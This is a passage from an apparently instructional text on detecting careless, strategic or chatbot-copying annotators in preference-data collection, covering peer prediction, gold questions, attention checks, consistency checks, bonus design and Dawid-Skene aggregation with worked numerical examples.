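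Speed is a weak clue that an annotator used a chatbot. Reviewers at OpenAI's contractors look for fast work, and so did 28 of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use. Yet suspected AI users in *A Penny for Your Prompts* took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the suspected users were faster.

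### What copied labels do to the data

A copied label records the chatbot's preference instead of the annotator's. If many annotators copy a chatbot that favors longer answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's bias as if it were a human preference. The effect is the same as if the annotators had chosen the longer answers out of habit.

Copying can also make the data look more reliable. On pairs where careful annotators split 60–40, two of them agree 52% of the time. If 30% of annotators copy the same chatbot, agreement rises to about 55%, even if the chatbot's choices are unrelated to what most people prefer.

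If the chatbot predicts people's choices, annotators who copy it can look excellent. In their study of crowdworkers who cheat with language models, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. A manager who ranks annotators by agreement could therefore rank a person copying GPT-4 above an expert. Gold questions don't expose the copying if the chatbot answers them correctly.

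### If the model's labels are better

A chatbot may do the job better than the annotator. In Veselovsky and colleagues' Prolific experiment, AI-written summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human-written ones. Asking people directly not to use AI also seemed to make the human-written summaries slightly worse. If the developer only wants good summaries, annotators who used a chatbot may have improved the dataset.

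But a developer who wants a model's labels can get them directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several judges and ways of prompting them, then used a language model in place of human annotators to reduce costs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists the models that labeled preference pairs using guidelines written for human annotators. Other researchers can examine those choices and repeat the labeling with a better model.

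When annotators copy a chatbot's answers without disclosing it, the developer pays for human work and doesn't know which model produced which label. The developer also counts copies of one judgment as several independent ones, so a majority vote can become less accurate even if each label becomes more accurate. The same can happen when annotators accept the same suggestions. If the developer knew about the model, it could add the model's label to independent human ones.

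A chatbot's accuracy doesn't matter when the developer wants to know what people prefer or needs human labels to test a model. One researcher told Velutharambath and colleagues that if AI output is good enough, there is no reason to use crowdworkers. But about half of the researchers who answered the question about AI help accepted it in some cases, such as factual tasks or polishing grammar. A developer can allow such help and ask annotators to disclose it.

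### Conditioned peer prediction

Peer prediction scores annotators by how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't need known correct answers. Ordinary versions can reward two annotators for copying the same chatbot. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a version that gives credit only for agreement that the chatbot's answers can't explain. It works on multiple-choice labels, which contain no writing style to analyze.

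1. The developer has a language model label the pairs, or a sample of them.
2. It groups the pairs by the model's label, so that all pairs on which the model chose A are together.
3. Within a group, it compares an annotator's answer on one pair with another annotator's answer on the same pair. She gains a point if they match.
4. It then compares her answer with the other annotator's answer on a different pair in the group. She loses a point if those match.
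5. It repeats this many times and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the pairs.

Suppose annotators judge ten pairs. The model chooses A on the first five, where the annotators answer as follows.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | A | A | A | A |
| Careful annotator Dana | A | A | B | B | B |
| Careful annotator Eli | A | A | A | B | B |
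| Copier | A | A | A | A | A |

On the other five pairs, the model chooses B and everyone's answers are reversed. Dana and Eli agree on four of the five pairs in each group, or 80%. Their answers on different pairs within a group match 40% of the time, so Dana's score is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The copier matches Eli on 60% of the pairs and on 60% of the comparisons between different pairs, so the copier's score is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.

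The next table also shows the scores without grouping, when the developer compares answers across all ten pairs.

| Who is compared | Match on the same pair | Score without grouping | Score with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana with Eli | 80% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Copier with Eli | 60% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.56 | 0 |

Two copiers score higher than two careful annotators when pairs are not grouped. Grouping reduces the copiers' score to zero, because each copier gives the same answer to every pair in a group and so matches the other as often on different pairs as on the same pair.

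### What the method assumes

The example assumes that the copiers' chatbot always gives the same label as the developer's model. But chatbots differ from one another, and even the same model may answer differently when asked twice. Copiers may therefore still agree with each other for reasons the developer's labels don't capture.

The method discourages every kind of cheating only if those remaining relationships are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five language models and found that the relationships usually weren't close to zero, even when all the labels came from one model.

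A weaker assumption is enough against naive cheaters, who answer some pairs honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that, among pairs with the same model label, two careful annotators' answers are more closely related than two copied answers, or than a copied answer and a careful one. This mostly held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where the measured relationship was 0.26 between two copied answers and 0.23 between two human ones. If many annotators copied GPT-4, they could raise each other's scores.

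The theory also treats the pairs as similar to one another and the annotators as interchangeable. The method requires several people to judge each pair and each person to judge many pairs. Human judgment must also be the standard, because if models are better than people at a factual task, the extra agreement among people may come from shared errors. The same problem can arise on preference pairs when two annotators habitually choose the longer answer. They will often agree in ways that the model's labels don't explain, and the method will reward them for it.

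### How well it detects cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. They replaced some annotators' labels with labels from a model and other annotators' labels with random or repetitive ones, varying the share of each kind of cheater up to 20%. They measured how often a randomly chosen original annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

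| Model the copiers used | With grouping | Without grouping | Standard error-rate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Mistral | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The standard method in the last column estimates each annotator's error rates from everyone's answers. It did as well or better for every model except GPT-4. A likely reason is that the weaker models' choices differed more from people's, which made copiers easier to detect. Today's chatbots are much stronger than GPT-4, so if their preferences are also closer to people's, the GPT-4 row is probably the best guide. But the cheaters were simulated, and real ones may use different prompts or change models.

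A developer who doesn't know which chatbot annotators use can calculate a score with each likely model and keep the lowest. Zhang and colleagues tried this with copiers divided between two models, and it was again the most reliable method across different mixes of cheaters. If every copier uses a different model, ordinary methods may be enough because the copiers don't agree with one another.

An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing annotators automatically. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators cheat, and the scores of cheaters and honest annotators follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches 50 of the cheaters would also flag about 64 honest annotators, so most of those flagged would be innocent. The scores could still help a manager decide whose work to examine.

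### Annotators who mix their judgment with the chatbot's

The method can reward annotators who form their own opinion and then combine it with a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example, which can be illustrated with 100 replies that the developer's model gave the same label. Two annotators must say whether each reply is harmful, and each has a chatbot to consult.

- On 20 replies, both annotators and both chatbots say no.
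- On 60, both annotators say yes, but at least one chatbot says no.
- On 10, everyone says yes.
- On the last 10, the first annotator says yes and the second says no, while both chatbots say yes.

If the annotators report their own opinions, they agree on 90 of the 100 replies. Their answers on different replies match 62% of the time, so their score is 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28. If each instead reports "yes" whenever either they or their chatbot says yes, the second annotator changes her answer on the last 10 replies, and they agree on all 100. Matches on different replies rise to 68%, but their score rises to 1.00 − 0.68 = 0.32, so they earn more by mixing in the chatbots' answers than by reporting only their own opinions.

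Mixing on every pair saves no work, but an annotator might read both answers and ask a chatbot only when she finds the choice difficult. Whether she copies then depends on what she thought of the pair, so she isn't a naive cheater and the method's guarantee doesn't cover her. Zhang and colleagues think that catching arbitrary mixing may require a developer to check many labels against known correct answers, which rarely exist for questions of taste.

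## Checks that catch low effort, and what they miss

Most checks on annotators catch people who barely read. Someone who occasionally guesses, judges responses by length or copies a good chatbot can pass nearly all of them, while careful annotators with unusual opinions sometimes fail. The table lists the checks in the order a developer would use them.

| Check | What it measures | Who may wrongly fail | Who may wrongly pass |
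|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Skill, and agreement with the developer's team | Careful people with different tastes | People who become careless once hired |
| Attention check | Whether the annotator read an instruction | Careful people who slip | People who skim |
| Gold questions | Accuracy on pairs with known answers | Careful people, if the pairs are unclear | Occasional guessers, chatbot users, strategic annotators |
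| Repeated pairs | Consistency | People judging close pairs | People with a fixed habit |
| Reversed pairs | Consistency when the answers switch sides | People judging close pairs | People who judge by length |
| Timing | Speed | Fast readers, people who struggle with the software | People who leave the page open |
| Agreement with others | Similarity to other annotators | People with minority views | People who share a common bias |
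| Written reasons | Ability to justify a choice | People writing in a second language | Chatbot users, people who justify a hasty choice well |

### Entry tests and what labs have published

OpenAI chose annotators for its early instruction-following models by four criteria, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI checked how well their labels agreed with its researchers' labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tasks and 6 out of 7 on the writing, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

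*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta used:

1. A timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style took about 50 minutes. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue.
2. In a test of 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
3. Candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions. They passed if they agreed with members of Meta's team on more than 26.
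4. Candidates wrote responses to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff graded each one by hand.

The third test is strict enough that a candidate who agrees with Meta's team on 80% of such questions has only a 23% chance of passing, compared with 81% for one who agrees on 90%. The test removes people with poor judgment if the questions have clear answers, but if some are matters of taste, it also selects people who think like the team.

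A short entry test can be cheap. *EgoNormia* (2025), a dataset about social norms, paid 350 people $1 each to take one, and 33% passed, so each admitted annotator cost about $3. Meta's 50-minute first test alone would cost $12.50 per candidate at $15 an hour. An entry test shows what people can do when they know they are being tested, which may be better than their work three weeks later.

Outsiders know little about current practice at the labs. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation for GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen and found few details on how the companies select and train annotators. He also criticized recent documents for not disclosing how the companies collect human feedback. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that no open model has yet been released with both its full human preference data and the methods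 used to collect it.

### Attention checks

Most attention checks tell the annotator which option to pick. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, used a version closer to the real task. A prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project, and only one answer would be an essay. The others would be a recipe, a joke and something about a Mediterranean cruise, so an annotator could pass with just a glance.

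During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two. Each person did ten training tasks, so the average person saw only about one test, and this rule alone could remove few people. The researchers also checked annotators in groups of 500 and didn't let a group start the main work until it had passed 85% of its tests.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used about ten checks per 100 items in its entry test, five in a pilot and three in the main round. All six annotators in the main round passed every check. The perfect scores are reassuring, but they gave the researchers no way to tell who worked most carefully.

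In the *DARC* (2026) protocol, about 10% of all items are attention checks or gold questions, which raises the cost of each usable label by about 11%. The protocol excludes annotators who fail more than two attention checks, a fixed limit that becomes stricter the longer someone works. An attentive annotator who slips on 2% of checks has a 32% chance of failing more than two out of 100. A limit on the share of failures is fairer to people who do a lot of work.

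A chatbot can follow an instruction to pick a certain option, so attention checks don't rule out AI use. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks in each bundle of 30 posts and discarded any bundle in which the annotator failed two. The researchers also told people not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who selected and copied text. They acknowledge that no protocol can fully exclude AI use.

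### Gold questions

Suppose a developer hides 20 gold questions among an annotator's pairs and requires 15 correct answers. An attentive annotator who gets 95% of such questions right will fail about once in 3,000 attempts, while one who guesses every answer will pass 2% of the time.

Someone who guesses on 30% of the pairs and is otherwise attentive gets 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5% right, and passes 85% of the time. The table shows the chance of passing with other pass marks.

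| Pass mark | Attentive | Guesses on 30% of pairs | Guesses on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | almost 100% | 85% | 2% |
| 17 of 20 | 98% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 18 of 20 | 92% | 26% | almost 0% |
| 89 of 100 | almost 100% | 3% | almost 0% |

A pass mark of 18 fails 8% of attentive annotators and still passes a quarter of those who guess on 30% of the pairs. Asking 100 questions separates the two groups much better, but at $1.75 per judgment it costs $175 per annotator. That is reasonable for a contractor who labels thousands of pairs but not for a crowdworker who labels ten.

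Gold questions must have clear answers. If attentive annotators choose the official answer only 73% of the time, 46% of them will get fewer than 15 out of 20 right.

In their study of golden questions, Liu and colleagues therefore choose pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. They calculate

certainty = 2 × |P(A preferred to B) − 1/2|

which is 0 when the reward model puts the chance at 50% and 1 when it has no doubt. The developer keeps the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then remove any that are unsuitable. Liu and colleagues tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's prediction matched over 90% of the recorded labels among the most certain tenth of pairs.

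This method can carry over the reward model's biases. A reward model that favors long answers will be most certain where the better answer is also the longer one, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer will get a perfect score. The experts can prevent this by including enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If the shorter answer is right on half of the 20 questions, this annotator gets only ten right and fails.

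### The experiment with 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues compared gold questions with instructed checks on Prolific. They asked 90 people to choose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were gold questions selected using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus for getting both checks right.

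| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs if they passed both checks | Accuracy if they failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good annotators. This is plausible, since a gold question requires the same judgment as the real task, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The gaps differ by 4.1 points, or about 0.3 of a question per person, which chance could easily produce with 45 people in each group. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results may not apply to close pairs.

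People who failed a check still got more than 80% of the other pairs right. Discarding all their work would lose many good labels.

### Why chatbot users and strategic annotators pass

If a pair is easy for a reward model, it is probably easy for a chatbot too, so an annotator who copies a good chatbot may get all 20 gold questions right. Clear questions protect attentive annotators, but they are also the easiest for copiers and are easy for hurried annotators.

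A strategic annotator may pass because none of the gold questions cover the subject he lies about. If the product of the shareholder described earlier comes up in 1% of pairs, a random set of 20 gold questions has an 82% chance of not mentioning it. If one question does mention it, he can answer that one falsely and still get the other 19 right. The developer could write gold questions about the product, but only if the developer already suspected a conflict of interest.

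Gold questions fail if annotators recognize them, because they can then answer those carefully and guess on the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend giving gold questions the same format as ordinary ones and using between a few tens and a hundred of them. They warn that a small set leaves the system open to manipulation.

### Repeated and reversed pairs

In the companion paper, Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring, which needs no known answers. The developer picks some of an annotator's pairs at random, shows them to her again, and counts how often her two choices match. If θ is the share of pairs she judges carefully, the chance of a match is

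1/2 + θ × (1 − δ) / 2

Here δ allows for honest inconsistency, so a fully careful annotator chooses differently the second time on a fraction δ/2 of the pairs. If δ is 0.1, she matches her earlier choice 95% of the time, and someone who guesses on 30% of the pairs matches 81.5% of the time. These percentages are the same as in the gold-question example, so repeated pairs would distinguish the two annotators as well as gold questions do.

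Repeating items adds a modest cost. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 100 labels per annotator, or 500 in all, which cost $250.

Liu and colleagues compare this with having an expert label some of the same pairs. Suppose the annotator and the expert would each choose the more popular answer 73% of the time when judging carefully. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 61% of pairs, and an annotator who guesses on 30% of pairs agrees with the expert on 57%. They estimate that even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of the four datasets they studied. They point out that a company able to pay for that much checking could have the experts do the labeling instead.

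Self-consistency monitoring works better only if δ is small, meaning that careful people have stable preferences even on pairs that divide the population. This assumption may be too optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, described earlier, people who repeated comparisons after three days made the same choice 68% of the time. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64. Someone who guessed on 30% of those pairs would make the same choice 63% of the time, and 100 repeats couldn't reliably distinguish that person from a careful one.

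The formula also assumes that an annotator who guesses on a pair the first time will guess again when it is repeated. If she instead decides afresh each time whether to guess, her match rate falls from 81.5% to 72%, and the formula gives θ as 0.49 instead of 0.7. The developer could still use the scores to compare annotators, but would badly underestimate how many pairs each one judged carefully.

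Repeated pairs don't catch annotators who have consistent habits, such as picking the longer answer, or those who copy the same chatbot or favor their own company. Ghafouri and colleagues add that repeated items don't distinguish annotators who have no real opinion from those who form one on the spot.

Swapping the two answers' positions when a pair is repeated catches annotators who click on one side without reading. Suppose an annotator clicks left without reading 30% of the time and is otherwise careful, with δ at 0.1. She picks the same answer again on 77% of repeats shown in the same order, but on only 68% of those shown in reversed order. Swapping adds no cost if the developer is already paying for repeats. The developer should look first at clear pairs, where careful annotators are unlikely to favor an answer for its position.

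### Timing

Working times are easy to record with software but hard to interpret, so they are better for choosing whose work to examine than for rejecting people. After every batch, *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) calculated each annotator's median time per story, how much that time varied, and their agreement with others, then graded the work of unusual annotators by hand. Other people redid about 360 responses from annotators who failed these checks.

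Automatically rejecting work with unusual completion times would penalize some careful annotators. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation software that they needed help by video call. Their completion times would have depended on that trouble as much as on their attention.

### Agreement with other annotators

Filtering by agreement is common and can remove a lot of data. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most. Its vendor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Together with further review, these filters excluded about half of all annotations, and chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also keeps the three annotations that agree most.

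Some of that rise is automatic. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three will always choose the same answer, so keeping the three most similar labels produces perfect agreement. Agreement also rises on a scale with more options, but by less. When careful people split 60–40 on a pair, the three labels kept are still always identical, and 32% of the time they favor the less popular answer.

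*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filters remove the right people. It used two datasets whose creators had already identified low-quality annotators, or spammers, from several kinds of evidence. One had safety ratings from 123 people, including 19 spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 MTurk workers, including 40 spammers. The filters scored annotators by their agreement with others or with statistical models of reliability, and removed those with the lowest scores.

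On the safety ratings, two of the three filters helped slightly when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine annotators. So a developer who knew 15% were spammers and removed the lowest 15% would have made the averages less accurate.

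The filters did badly because most spammers gave labels that looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but the filters worked best against random answers. Repeating the most common answer can produce high agreement with other annotators. If careful annotators say "no" 70% of the time on every item, two of them agree 58% of the time, but someone who always says "no" agrees with them 70% of the time.

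Fleisig and colleagues had only two suitable datasets, partly because researchers rarely keep the labels they reject. Some of the original decisions about who was a spammer may also have been wrong.

### Why low agreement doesn't prove carelessness

Carelessness hardly affects agreement on close pairs. If careful annotators split 60–40 on each close pair, someone who guesses on 30% of them agrees with a careful annotator 51% of the time, compared with 52% for two careful annotators.

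The format of the task matters too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data in two formats, with two students per pair. In one format, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and marked how much better it was.

| | Rating single answers | Choosing between two |
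|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Items with strong disagreement | 9.8% | 13% |
| Agreement without those items | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but the students mostly disagreed about different items in each. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give about 0.11. An annotator who looks like an outlier in one format may therefore look normal in the other.

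Language models did not help predict which items would divide people. The items that pairs of models disagreed on had an overlap of less than 0.07 with those that divided the students. The models often agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with people.

Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the different patterns of disagreement largely to the task format. But careless mistakes would also fall on different items each time, and the students didn't repeat the same format, so the study can't separate the two explanations. It does show that a filter can be misleading. Removing the disputed items sharply raised agreement between students, but the share of pairs on which a student expressed the same preference in both formats rose only from 60% to 62%.

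Filtering does the most harm when the annotators who disagree belong to the same group. *NUTMEG* (2025) shows in simulations that standard models of annotator quality can score consistent disagreement between groups as poor work. Its own method tries to recover the minority's answers separately, but careless annotators make this harder. As the share of spam rose from zero to 25%, the method's accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.2%.

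One annotator in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* passed the attention checks but had an average agreement of only 0.13 with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded this annotator, who may have been careless, may have misunderstood the question, or may have had a different idea of what counts as negative. The agreement score can't distinguish between these explanations.

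For *Safe RLHF* (2023), the vendor's reviewers checked each batch before the research team did. The researchers set the required agreement below 100% because they considered full agreement unrealistic and too expensive, and worried that insisting on it would introduce their own biases.

### Written reasons

Asking annotators to explain their choices makes random clicking more work and gives reviewers something to read. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, annotators explained every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards. Auditors graded explanations from more than 1,000 training conversations as low, medium or high quality, and a group could start the main work only if at least 85% were medium or high. During the main work, the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted the same text or seemed to have used AI. Over the whole project,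 they removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

Annotators had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor could audit them, even for answers in French, Hindi, Italian or Portuguese. A careful annotator with limited English may write a poor explanation or use a chatbot to translate a good one. Either could make the annotator look careless or dishonest.

An annotator can give a good reason for a choice without having judged the answers well. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify annotators' explanations, and found that 90.1% mentioned factors related to substance while only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers took this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked. But someone who chose an answer for its length can call it "more complete", and in Wu's experiment with swapped choices, people gave convincing reasons for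 choices they never made.

### Reviewing people before rejecting them

Using many checks increases the risk of rejecting careful people. If eight independent checks each wrongly fail 3% of careful annotators, about 22% of them will fail at least one.

An example in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) combines several checks rather than relying on one. Each batch of 40 questions about offensive tweets included one attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets with obvious ratings. The researchers dropped every batch with two or more failures, which removed 12% of the data. If a careful annotator fails each check 5% of the time, she loses about 2% of her batches. Someone who guesses on 30% of the questions fails each check about 18% of the time and loses about 22%. If a careful annotator does fail two checks, dropping her batch is a smaller mistake than dismissing her.

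*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful images, used software to flag annotators and left the final decision to reviewers. The software flagged them for failed attention checks, inconsistent answers, unusual working times and a high number of "not harmful" ratings, since someone who always gives that rating might pass the other checks. Reviewers then considered whether each mistake was reasonable. Choosing "unsure" or explaining an unusual answer counted in the annotator's favor, and thoughtful comments could keep their data in the study. Reviewers have this evidence only if the form includes an "unsure" option and a comment box.

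## Pay, aggregation and training corrections, matched to each failure

A developer that finds poor labels can change how it pays annotators, combine several people's labels for each pair, or correct for errors during training. Changing pay can make annotators more careful. Combining labels and correcting the training loss help mainly with independent errors, and both can make shared errors worse.

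### A bonus for passing a test

A common contract pays every annotator a base amount plus a bonus for passing a test, such as answering enough gold questions correctly. In the golden-questions study, Liu and colleagues show that annotators respond by lowering their effort toward the minimum needed to pass.

The annotator in the effort model values the bonus at 10 and the effort of judging a share θ of the pairs carefully at −8θ². She gets 95% of gold questions right when she judges them carefully and 50% when she guesses. The pass mark is 85%, which is her average score if she judges 78% of pairs carefully. The table shows the level of effort that is best for her.

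| Gold questions | Share of pairs she judges carefully | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 89% |
| 100 | 89% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 99% |
| Unlimited | just over 78% | almost 100% |

A longer test makes an annotator's score depend less on luck, so one who only wants to pass needs a smaller safety margin and can put in less effort. The developer could raise the pass mark to restore that effort, but the annotator would again aim just above it, where luck still decides some results.

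If her effort stayed fixed, this uncertainty would shrink exponentially as the test grew. Because she adjusts her effort, the variance of the result and the developer's loss from not seeing that effort both fall only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Halving the loss means going from 20 questions to about 59, or from 100 to about 320.

In their companion paper, Liu and colleagues study pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under this contract, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of questions halves it. They prove that no contract has a better rate, but the rate doesn't determine which contract is cheaper when the test is short. If the annotator in the example earned 0.28 for each percentage point above 50%, she would judge 79% of pairs carefully and expect to earn 9.9, however long the test. With the pass-or-fail bonus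 and 20 questions, she would judge 91% carefully and expect to earn 8.9. This comparison leaves out her dislike of uncertain pay, which the theory includes.

Steady pay is safer than a pass-or-fail bonus when annotators are tired. If tiredness makes effort twice as burdensome for an annotator, the bonus is no longer worth pursuing, and she does best to guess on nearly every pair. With steady pay, she still judges 39% of pairs carefully.

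### Experiments on pay

In 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led MTurk workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. But paying for a completed quota produced better work at a lower cost than paying an equivalent rate per piece.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that pay could improve quality too. In the study, 1,000 MTurk workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes in an article for a base payment of $0.50. Some could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and these workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus. An unconditional extra $1 produced the same gain but cost $1.50 per worker, compared with $0.97 for the conditional bonus. Each additional mistake found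 therefore cost about $0.36 with the conditional bonus and $0.77 with the unconditional one.

In follow-up experiments, a bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect. Pass marks of 25% and 75% gave similar gains, but a pass mark of 100% didn't clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Ho and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to what workers think they must do to get paid at all. When the researchers promised the base payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. People who fear rejection are already working under a kind of performance pay, and a higher payment gives them more to lose.

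Bonuses also helped people spot differences between images, but did little for transcribing handwriting and nothing measurable for transcribing speech. The handwriting transcriptions were already 95% accurate without a bonus. Speech transcriptions were only 75% accurate, but workers who spent longer did no better, so more effort probably wouldn't have helped them make out the heavy accents. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check whether workers who spend more time do better work. But careful people may just be slower, so offering a bonus to a random half of the pilot group would be a better test.

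On preference pairs, a bonus should likewise help most where careful reading reveals the better answer.

Clearer instructions may be a cheaper first step. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment with 307 people labeling images. An accuracy bonus raised accuracy by 3%, but clear rules raised it more cheaply once the researchers counted the annotators' time.

Workers must also believe that the bonus will arrive. In a survey of MTurk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73% said bonuses make them try harder, but some trusted only bonuses from reputable employers. One worker warned that very high pay rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

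Some bonuses reward consistency or agreement even when the work is poor. *CRACKS* (2024) paid people $0.12 per image for marking geological faults, plus $1 for each batch in which they were consistent enough. In preference work, someone who always picks the longer answer would earn every consistency bonus. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes an experiment in which penalizing workers for disagreeing with others raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5, from 2.08. But if most annotators share a bad habit, that penalty falls on the ones who don't. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) advises choosing a measure that reflects the task's goal and testing the bonus in a pilot.

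### Weighting annotators by their errors

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators the same influence. The Dawid-Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, weights each person's labels by their estimated error rates. It needs no known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas, which amount to these steps:

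1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first estimate of its correct label.
2. Treat these estimates as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each answer when a given label is correct.
3. Recalculate how probable each label is for each item, using the formula below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each label in proportion to its probability, until the results stop changing.

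P(label k is correct) ∝ (overall share of label k) × (product, over annotators, of the chance of their answer if k is correct)

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B are equally common overall, the odds in favor of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4, so A is 80% likely to be correct even though it lost the vote.

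The method can also learn an annotator's habit of favoring longer or shorter answers if the developer records each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of left or right. Suppose an annotator chooses the longer answer on 95% of pairs where it is better and on 70% of pairs where it is worse. Her vote for a longer answer multiplies the odds that it is better by only 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4, compared with 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 for a shorter one.

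*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with three labels per item. When annotators missed true matches more often than they reported false ones, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the labels and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. Weighting each annotator by a single reliability score did no better than majority voting. Without adversarial annotators, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3 and 3.5 points.

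Part of Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority voting comes from reversing the votes of annotators who are usually wrong. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), adversarial annotators made majority voting much less accurate, while Dawid-Skene kept the lowest error. But an annotator who lies only about the product of a company he owns shares in would keep almost his full weight.

Dawid-Skene assumes that every item has one correct label, so, like majority voting, it hides how close the two options in a pair were. A variant called GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty, but it makes the same assumption.

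### How shared errors defeat aggregation

Suppose five annotators judge 100 clear pairs, and the shorter answer is better in half of them. Two annotators are always right, and three always choose the longer answer. The majority therefore chooses the longer answer every time. Dawid-Skene starts from these votes, so it rates the three as perfect and the two careful annotators as right only half the time. The next round produces the same labels, so the procedure stops. If only two of the five had the habit, the majority would be right on every pair, and the method would detect the habit.

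*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of majority voting approaches the fraction of cases in which something the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

Shared errors also limited aggregation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which used nine language models as judges. On a test of how one sentence relates to another, Dawid-Skene was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items in the study, so no weighting of their votes could have recovered the correct labels. Human annotators may share errors less often, or on different items.

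*JABER* (2026) considers two explanations when judges agree. Either the label is right, or the judges share a lasting bias, such as one toward longer responses. It updates the probability of each explanation as new judgments arrive. These judgments can distinguish between the two only if some come from people or models without the bias.

### Estimating how attentive ordinary users are

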